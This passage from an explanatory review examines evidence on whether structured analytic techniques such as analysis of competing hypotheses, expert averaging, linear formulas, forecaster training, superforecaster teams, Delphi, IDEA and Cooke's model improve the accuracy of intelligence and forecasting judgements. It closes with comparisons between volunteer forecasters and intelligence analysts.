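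The untrained analysts' probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average and the ACH group's by 26. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage, but that range makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The two groups were also about equally bad at ranking the hypotheses, which is all that ACH's defenders could say the method claims to do.

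ACH did help analysts judge which facts were useful. The analysts rated the usefulness of each of the 12 facts, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each fact improved the chance of naming the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the untrained group. Yet in the untrained group, analysts who were better at spotting useful facts were also more accurate, while in the ACH group they were not. Mandel and colleagues suggested that working through the matrix row by row draws attention to the value of each fact, but that ACH then gives analysts a poor rule for combining the facts.

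Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the notes that the 50 analysts made during the same experiment. The ACH group used the base rates less than the untrained group did, as expected from the design of the matrix. But 80% of the untrained analysts drew up their own matrix, and most of the ACH group counted supporting evidence despite their instructions. The experiment therefore compared an official structure with ones that analysts invented for themselves, and it provides little evidence about how analysts would perform with no structure at all.

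### Correcting and averaging the same judgements

The four tribes covered every possibility, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. People often overstate the parts of a whole when they judge each part separately.

Mandel and colleagues corrected this by replacing each analyst's answers with the closest set that adds up to 100%. Suppose the answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The correction removes the extra 20 points by taking 5 off each answer, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

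This correction is certain to help if accuracy means squared error summed over the four answers, as in the Brier score. If the third tribe is the right one, the original answers score

0.2² + 0.3² + (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3² = 0.58

and the corrected ones

0.15² + 0.25² + (1 − 0.35)² + 0.25² = 0.57.

The improvement is 0.01 whichever tribe is right. The correct values also add up to 100%, so removing the shared excess always brings the set of answers closer to them. The correction cannot improve the ranking, because it lowers every answer by the same amount.

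In the experiment, correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and the difference between the ACH and untrained groups almost disappeared. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of this benefit. Neither step required the analysts to learn anything or receive new information.

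These gains look less impressive when compared with some simple alternatives. By the researchers' figures, someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by about 14 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Someone who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the base rates would have been off by about 10 points, nearly matching the corrected average of 50 people. Averaging reduced error even when the answers were random numbers, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But it improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts, so their judgements contained some information that averaging brought out.

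### Doubtful sources

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with the vaguer language that analysts normally see. The 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, they saw a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official grades for reliability and credibility.

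Participants stated what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers. For example, a participant might read "likely" as 75%, trust a weak informant 55% of the time and trust an excellent one 95% of the time. The background check points to a street artist, which gives that answer a probability of 75%, and the weak informant's agreement raises it to about 79%. When the excellent informant says the suspect is in a gang, the probability of a street artist falls to about 16%.

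Participants who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) came no closer than those who did not to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave from their own readings of the evidence. Both groups were much too cautious. After correction for totals above 100%, their answers averaged 13 percentage points from 50%, when their own readings justified 33. ACH users were also slightly less consistent when the same case appeared with its two labels swapped. In their matrices, evidence they considered no better than a coin toss still moved the scores about a third as much as perfect evidence.

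This experiment measured consistency with the participants' own beliefs, so it cannot show who was right about a suspect. The ACH group's training was a single slide and on-screen instructions, much less than an agency course. The experiment is useful mainly because it rules out one explanation for the earlier result, that ACH had failed only because the evidence was unnaturally precise.

Other trials have not shown that ACH improves judgement either. Karvetski and Mandel report that in Whitesmith's (2019) trial, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH with law students. The ACH group judged a suspect's guilt no differently from students who had merely read about cognitive biases, though only about a third of the ACH group said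 they had used the matrix.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that participants tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as two separate pieces of evidence, and that making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An ACH matrix gives a repeated fact its own row and score, which encourages the double counting that makes redundant information harmful.

The best result for a method of this kind comes from an older study, which the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000. Artner and colleagues report that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one of the study's two experiments and had little effect in the other.

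### When a remedy causes the opposite fault

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) offered two general reasons why such techniques might fail. One is that a bias usually has an opposite, and a technique designed to correct a bias can produce the opposite one.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80%, but one analyst says 95% and another says 65%. Each 15-point error adds 0.0225 to that analyst's expected Brier score. A technique that makes people consider more alternatives might pull both forecasts 15 points towards 50%. The first analyst's forecast would then be correct at 80%, but the second's would fall to 50% and its penalty would rise to 0.09, four times as large.

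Whether such a technique helps an agency therefore depends on whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident. The experts in the racing and case-file experiments were overconfident, but Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Making those forecasts more extreme removed much of the error, and teaching the analysts to doubt themselves would probably have increased it.

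The other reason is noise, meaning random variation in judgement. Breaking a problem into parts replaces one judgement with several, and each can be wrong. Suppose an event requires three steps, each with an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, so the event has a 51% chance. If an analyst's estimate of each step is typically off by 10 percentage points at random, the combined estimate will typically be off by about 11. Breaking up the problem helps only if the analyst's direct estimate would have been worse than that.

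ACH can also turn small differences of judgement into opposite conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagined three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count against hypothesis A and three stronger ones count against B. The analysts differ only in how readily they rate evidence "very inconsistent" (−2) rather than "inconsistent" (−1). All three give A a score of −5. The first, who uses −2 readily, gives B −6 and favours A. The second gives B −5, a tie. The third, who reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and favours B. (Mandel and colleagues report the first and third results the wrong way round.)

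### The case for the techniques

Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable conclusion in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. He systematically reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. He repeated his favourable judgement of ACH in a 2017 article. Mandel and colleagues called that judgement unwarranted because the earlier ACH experiments were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured the accuracy of probabilities.

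Coulthart concluded that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. His finding also counts against ACH as Heuer designed it, because analysts add up the negative ratings and ignore the positive ones.

A flexible procedure may work better than a fixed one. Researchers led from Syracuse University compared unaided reasoning, a fixed sequence of steps, and TRACE, a web application that let people choose how to work through a problem. TRACE users produced the best reasoning. However, the researchers graded written arguments, and a well-argued report can still give the wrong probability.

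Many defenders of these techniques would say that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that the quality of analysis was a better standard, because a probability is hard to prove right or wrong. On this view, a matrix or a list of assumptions is useful because it leaves a record. A colleague can see which report most influenced the judgement, and a policymaker who distrusts an assumption can ask how the conclusion would change without it. If the judgement turns out badly, investigators can find the step that failed.

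Artner and colleagues looked for benefits from structured techniques in 63 published intelligence papers. Only 18 showed signs of using one. Those papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from conclusions somewhat better, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. But in one part of the sample, most papers that included scenarios did not explain how the analysts had arrived at them, so readers could not check the reasoning. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects where several outcomes were already plausible.

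A record is valuable only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the experiment with British analysts, ACH users identified the useful evidence well but then gave probabilities that hardly reflected it. Someone auditing their matrices would have seen sensible ratings and learned little about why the final numbers were wrong. If analysts instead write down explicit probabilities and combine them using Bayes' rule, an auditor can check whether the conclusion follows.

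### Aids that combine the evidence

Aids that help people combine evidence according to the rules of probability have shown more promising results for accuracy. One of the simplest is to replace percentages with counts. In the border example, 1,000 similar build-ups would include 800 exercises, 150 bluffs and 50 attacks. Army hospitals would stock up on blood in 240 of the exercises, 75 of the bluffs and 45 of the attacks. Of the 360 build-ups with that sign, 45 are attacks, or 12.5%. The counts include the base rate from the start, so the analyst cannot forget it.

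Mandel (2015) taught intelligence analysts to draw such counts as a branching tree. Before the training, 53% of them chose, in all eight problems, the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and afterwards 83% did. Their probability judgements also improved.

Bayesian networks apply the same rules to harder problems. A network is a diagram of how events influence one another, with probabilities attached, and software recalculates those probabilities as evidence is added. BARD, a web platform developed by a team led from Monash University in Australia, helps groups without specialist training build a network together. Members work alone first, then compare their models and revise them. In the team's trials, BARD users came closer to the correct Bayesian solutions of invented problems than people who had received only general training in probabilistic reasoning. Participants were given most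 of the necessary probabilities. On a real political question, the group would have to supply them, and the software would still produce a result if they were wrong.

Evidence on whether the other common techniques improve accuracy is thin or unfavourable. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Advocates reply that scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers for several futures, which is a reasonable purpose but different from predicting accurately. Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view under attack, which seems at odds with Coulthart's favourable review. They found little or no evidence on whether assumptions checks or lists of warning signs correct the errors they target.

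Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has been tested more than any other of these techniques, and the controlled trials since 2018 give no good reason to expect it to make judgements more accurate. An agency that wants better probabilities from the evidence it already has would do better to ask three analysts for separate estimates, adjust each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and average the results.

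## Which ways of organising forecasters have improved accuracy?

Several forecasting aids draw little on the intelligence manuals. Researchers have averaged three analysts' separate estimates, replaced experts with simple formulas, trained volunteers in probability, sorted them into teams, and run expert panels by fixed rules. To show that structure improved accuracy, researchers have to compare forecasters who use structured methods with forecasters who have the same information but don't use them. Studies of formulas come closest to this comparison because researchers could give the expert and the formula the same numbers.

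### Replacing the expert with a formula

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist saw 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 patients and rated the patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced their ratings. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses, so each formula was only a simplified copy of how one psychologist rated patients.

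Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modelled on. The average correlation with the true diagnoses (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons.

Goldberg explained this with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

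judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula for the diagnoses, and G is the agreement between that formula and the judge's own. Rₛ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula, and C measures whether the ratings' departures from that formula contain any insight. When the judge's formula is used in place of the judge, there are no departures, so Rₛ is 1, the second term is zero and the accuracy is G × Rₑ.

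For the typical psychologist, G × Rₑ was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Straying from the formula reduced this to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. Insight that the formula had missed added back less than 0.05, so the psychologists lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that insight.

Replacing individual psychologists with formulas that modelled their judgments produced only a small gain, and not in every case. In one group of 181 patients, the typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the typical formula. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling them individually, and raised the correlation to 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings.

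Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the experts' weights mattered. He and a colleague put all the variables on a common scale and kept the direction of each effect, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each problem, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations between the resulting predictions and the true outcomes.

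| Prediction | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights from known outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

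Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. The exact weights matter little because formulas whose weights have the same signs tend to give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Equal weights can also beat weights calculated from known outcomes, because calculated weights are unreliable unless there are at least 15 or 20 cases for each variable.

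Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and coding variables but bad at combining them. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

Some of these comparisons overstate the formulas' advantage. The judges' figure of 0.19 for faculty ratings is based on only 23 students, while the formulas had 111. The judges were also an admissions committee that had already rejected the applicants it liked least, so the remaining students varied less and any skill the committee had was harder to detect.

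Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas modelled on their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later put the financial ratios on a different scale, and 72% of the formulas then beat the officers they were modelled on. The result therefore depended on the choice of scale, which Goldberg changed after seeing the first result. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, did better than either version of the formulas, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

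*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined many studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In much of this literature, the experts had all the data used in the formula, and sometimes more, so the formulas' advantage did not come from extra information about the case. But many formulas used weights calculated from past cases with known outcomes, and the experts may have lacked that information.

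A formula of this sort needs many similar cases that people can describe with the same few variables. Hospitals and banks have such cases, but a forecaster who is asked whether a particular government will fall by the summer usually does not, and needs an aid that leaves the judgement to people.

### An hour of training

The largest test of such aids began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) described how their team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments inside the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The project started with 2,246 volunteers and asked 199 questions over two years, such as whether Silvio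 Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training encouraged them to imagine more possible futures, but also warned them not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%.

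Both courses improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. The scenario result is mildly encouraging for the intelligence agencies, because *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) described the scenario course as very similar to training the agencies already used. But the course combined several lessons, and the rule about adding up probabilities may explain some of the improvement.

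Chang and colleagues followed the experiment for four years, during which the training changed but never took more than an hour. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each year, a modest gain, but few other aids take so little time. A forecaster with an average score of 0.200 would improve to between 0.178 and 0.188.

Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement. But the experiment did not hold information constant, because all the forecasters could read whatever they liked. Those trained to look for base rates and polls may have found facts that untrained forecasters missed. Chang and colleagues also could not say which parts of the training worked.

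The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated men, and the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the results may not apply to professional analysts or to forecasts years ahead. Training also did not help on every question. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, about the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, and trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals. A good method will sometimes score worse on a question like this, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

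### Teams and superforecasters

The same experiment varied how much contact forecasters had with one another. Some worked alone, others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and the rest joined online teams of up to 25. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of a question. These scores add up the squared error for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

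| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1: team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1: team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
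| Year 2: team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first year, untrained teams were barely better than untrained individuals in a question's first week, but their scores were 29% lower (lower is better) in its last week. Team members sent one another articles as well as arguments, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Given this and the timing, part of the teams' advantage probably came from the extra information members shared.

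Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters and those in teams still did better after adjusting for later starts and more frequent updates. This adjustment cannot show whether they read more news or reasoned better about the same news. Team members also received extra instruction in judging evidence and criticising each other constructively, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion.

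At the end of the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in five teams. These superforecasters (generalists with a top record in past tournaments) beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. Their forecasts in the first week of a question scored about as well as those of untrained individuals in its last week.

The researchers chose the superforecasters for their past success, so the comparison with regular teams was not randomised. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. Measuring how much the elite teams added would have required leaving half of the top performers to work alone.

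Some of the winners' first-year success must have been luck, so their lead should have shrunk in the second year even if they kept all their skill. But Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reported no such decline for two years in a row. Something about the new arrangement probably made up for the lost luck, whether it was better teammates, greater effort or the honour of selection. The winners' skill was also real, since Tetlock and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, found that individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped to predict them.

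### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Averaging forecasts cannot give a worse Brier score than the group's average score. Whatever happens,

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, for a mean of 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the distance between each forecast and the average, and it is the same if the event does not happen. The average may still be less accurate than the best forecaster in the group. Averaging does not reduce the error when all the forecasters give the same answer, however many there are.

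This leads to a limit on what extra forecasters can add. Suppose there are m forecasters whose errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and suppose that any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

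If n forecasters made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that m dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number, n, of independent ones. The table gives n, which approaches 1/ρ as m grows.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit on numbers |
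|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and recruiting another 90 adds only about 0.6. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6, which is more than a panel of any size can reach at 0.3. Experts who trained together and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so someone assembling a panel should look for people with different sources and methods before adding more people.

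Goldberg's 29 psychologists seem to have come close to the limit, so adding more of the same kind would probably have achieved almost nothing. By similar algebra, the rise from 0.28 to 0.35 implies that any two psychologists' ratings had a correlation of about 0.6. Three of them together would then have reached about 0.32, achieving more than half of the gain from all 29.

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two clues together multiply the odds by 7/3 twice and justify about 84%. To allow for this, a statistician can move the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula turns an average of p into

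pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, it turns 70% into 84%, the correct answer here. But if both forecasters found the same clue, 70% was already correct, and extremising would raise the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. Teams that share their evidence should therefore need less adjustment than people who work alone.

The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm used extremising, gave some forecasters more weight than others, and discounted old forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that extremising improved averages of the tournament's forecasts. Such comparisons use the same forecasts before and after the adjustment, so they hold the forecasters' information constant. But the statistician needs past questions with known outcomes to choose how far to extremise, and the amount that suits one group may be wrong for another.

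### Delphi

Structured elicitation makes averaging one step in a full procedure for running a panel. The oldest version is Delphi, developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, often with anonymous reasons from people whose answers were far from the rest. The experts revise their estimates, and after two or more rounds the organiser takes the median or mean. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or talkative member from dominating.

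In an early trial of Delphi, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. No such attack took place, so nobody could check whether the experts had become more accurate as they moved closer to agreement. Harold Sackman, another RAND researcher, complained in 1974 that Delphi studies often ignored scientific standards and that some of the agreement came from pressure to conform.

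Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two, which shows a benefit beyond averaging alone. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. However, many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions instead of experts forecasting in their own field. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group procedures, so the exact procedure may not matter much.

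### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues developed, allows more open discussion. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives a best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible values. For quantities, experts also state how confident they are that their range contains the true value. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers, without names, and leads a discussion in which members explain their reasoning, share sources and settle what the question means. Members don't have to agree on an answer. They each make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these, usually by taking the mean.

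Suppose three experts first estimate that a reef will lose 10%, 20% and 60% of its coral. In discussion, the third learns that the question covers one year, not five, and lowers the estimate to 25%. The mean falls from 30% to about 18%. Averaging the first answers would have combined two one-year estimates with a five-year estimate.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants randomly divided into eight groups. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved accuracy further, partly by removing misunderstandings like the one above. Because the study compared the same people's first and second answers, it controlled for ability but not for information, since participants could share facts and had more time to think. A stricter test would give other participants the same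 extra time and documents but no discussion.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives better judges more influence and doesn't have experts discuss their answers as a group. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

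These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the middle intervals and one above the highest. The model calculates the probability that a calibrated expert's counts would differ from this pattern at least as much as the actual expert's did. If the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, that probability is about 0.62. For an overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, it is about 0.0001.

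The organiser calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, one or two experts often determine most of the combined answer.

An obvious weakness of Cooke's early evidence was that he and Louis Goossens compared the weighted answers with simple averages on the same calibration questions they had used to set the weights. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this favoured the weighted answers. When he held back some questions for testing, the weighted answers did better than the simple averages in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

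Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) repeated the comparison with 33 later studies, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest as a test. The weighted answers scored higher than the simple averages in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They were less well calibrated but much more precise. An organiser who needs narrow ranges might accept that trade-off, while one who mainly worries about an extreme result falling outside the range might prefer the simple average.

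Both combinations used the same experts' answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting well. But it concerned calibration questions, and an expert who does well on those may not do equally well on the question the panel was convened to answer. Good calibration questions are especially hard to write when that question is about something that has never happened.

### Which components carry the gains

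The best-supported gains in accuracy come from combining the same evidence consistently and from averaging separate judgements. Researchers tested both methods while holding the information fixed, and neither requires experts to think differently.

Training in base rates and probability has also improved accuracy repeatedly, though by a smaller amount. Discussion helps when people have first written down their own estimates, though some of its value comes from the facts they exchange. The superforecasters had by far the best scores, but nobody knows how much of their advantage came from organisation and how much from finding 60 unusually good forecasters who were willing to work hard. Selecting them also depended on knowing how earlier forecasts had turned out, as did weighting experts and choosing how far to extremise.

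## What happens when better method and more information are tested against each other?

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had training, teammates and a good formula for combining their forecasts, but they worked from public sources. During the same tournament, US intelligence analysts with access to classified reports forecast many of the same events on a government network. Comparing the two groups seems to test better method against more information, and people often cite the result as proof that method matters more.

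### Analysts with secrets, volunteers without

The analysts used a prediction market, in which people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that would pay 100 points costs 70, the traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 70%. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues compared prices on this Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) with the project's forecasts on 139 questions between August 2013 and May 2014. Their 2015 paper is unpublished, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) gives its main figures. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 35% lower.

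The popular version of this result, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30%, predates Goldstein's paper. In November 2013, *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported, based on a leak, that the tournament's top forecasters were doing about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The comparison that Goldstein later wrote up did not end until six months after that report. In 2017, members of the project cited Goldstein's paper as evidence that superforecasters had a 30% lead.

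Goldstein compared the analysts' prediction market with all the project's forecasters who answered surveys, not with superforecasters alone. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* explains that he did so because the superforecasters had no market of their own that year. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that no superforecaster-only pool took part.

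Leech and Yagudin mainly object that the 35% lead partly reflects different ways of combining forecasts. The project weighted and extremised its volunteers' forecasts, basing the weights on their records, expertise and psychological test results, while the analysts' combined forecasts came only from market prices. When the project ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, it did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Whether volunteers with public information beat the analysts therefore depended on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts.

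| Average Brier score | Prediction market | Individual forecasts, best formula |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with classified information | 0.23 | not tried |
| Volunteers with public information | about the same | 0.15 |

The left-hand column suggests that secret information added little, and the bottom row suggests that a better formula added a lot. But the analysts and volunteers differed in more than their information. The volunteers, for example, received gift cards for taking part. Nobody knows how many analysts were trading on questions within their own specialty. Analysts may also have trusted secret reports too much because they were secret. And the government could ask the public only questions that were safe to publish, which probably excluded many questions where secret information helps most.

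The bottom row has problems too. Goldstein's team picked the best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The scoring may also have helped the volunteers. Each question's score was the average of its daily Brier scores, and some questions could close early. For example, a question about whether a leader will fall by June closes as soon as he falls. If he falls on the first day, that day's forecast determines the whole score, but if he survives, it may count for a hundredth of the score or less. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of such events. The project rewarded its survey forecasters on this measure, while both markets used a rule that did not encourage exaggeration.

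*Are markets more accurate than polls?* describes a cleaner test of how to combine forecasts. Participants traded on geopolitical events and had to state before each trade how likely they thought the event was, so the researchers had prices and stated beliefs from the same people at the same moment. When the researchers combined the beliefs using formulas that had worked before, the forecasts were at least as accurate as the prices, and using both beliefs and prices was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders therefore had information that the prices did not reflect. The same may have been true of the intelligence analysts, in which case the missing entry in the table would be lower than 0.23.

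Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of experts with a crowd of forecasters, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues. The forecasters were ahead by only about 3%.

### Intelligence reports against the market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with the agencies' own written reports. The report writers and the traders all worked inside the intelligence community, so the difference in information was smaller than in Goldstein's comparison. The reports were also traditional analysis at its best, since each gave the consensus of leading specialists from several agencies.

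The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted them as questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, these estimates differed from the outcome (1 or 0) by 0.416, and the market prices on the same days differed from it by 0.302.

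The traders had newer information, because the questions usually reached the market at least a month after the report came out. To allow for this, the readers also estimated what each report implied given events since its publication. That reduced the reports' error only to 0.394, so the reports' age seems to explain about a fifth of the gap. The market's lead was also smallest for the oldest reports, although these covered different questions. Stastny and Lehner concluded that method accounted for most of the difference, but acknowledged that the traders together may have known more than any report's authors.

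Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study measured the five readers more than the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and the two numbers correlated at 0.52. The readers' personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, though each reader had worked alone. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored worse, at 0.252. The market's apparent advantage might therefore have come from the difficulty of turning a vague report into a number.

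The two researchers replied that some correlation was inevitable because both numbers were forecasts of the same event. Readers' personal forecasts had an average correlation of 0.43 with their own estimates of what the reports implied, and still 0.26 with other readers' estimates. The researchers calculated that personal opinion explained only about 12% of the variation in the estimates. They also argued that a report is only as accurate as what its readers take from it. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. For a policymaker, that is a serious fault in the reports, and stating a probability would fix it without any new intelligence.

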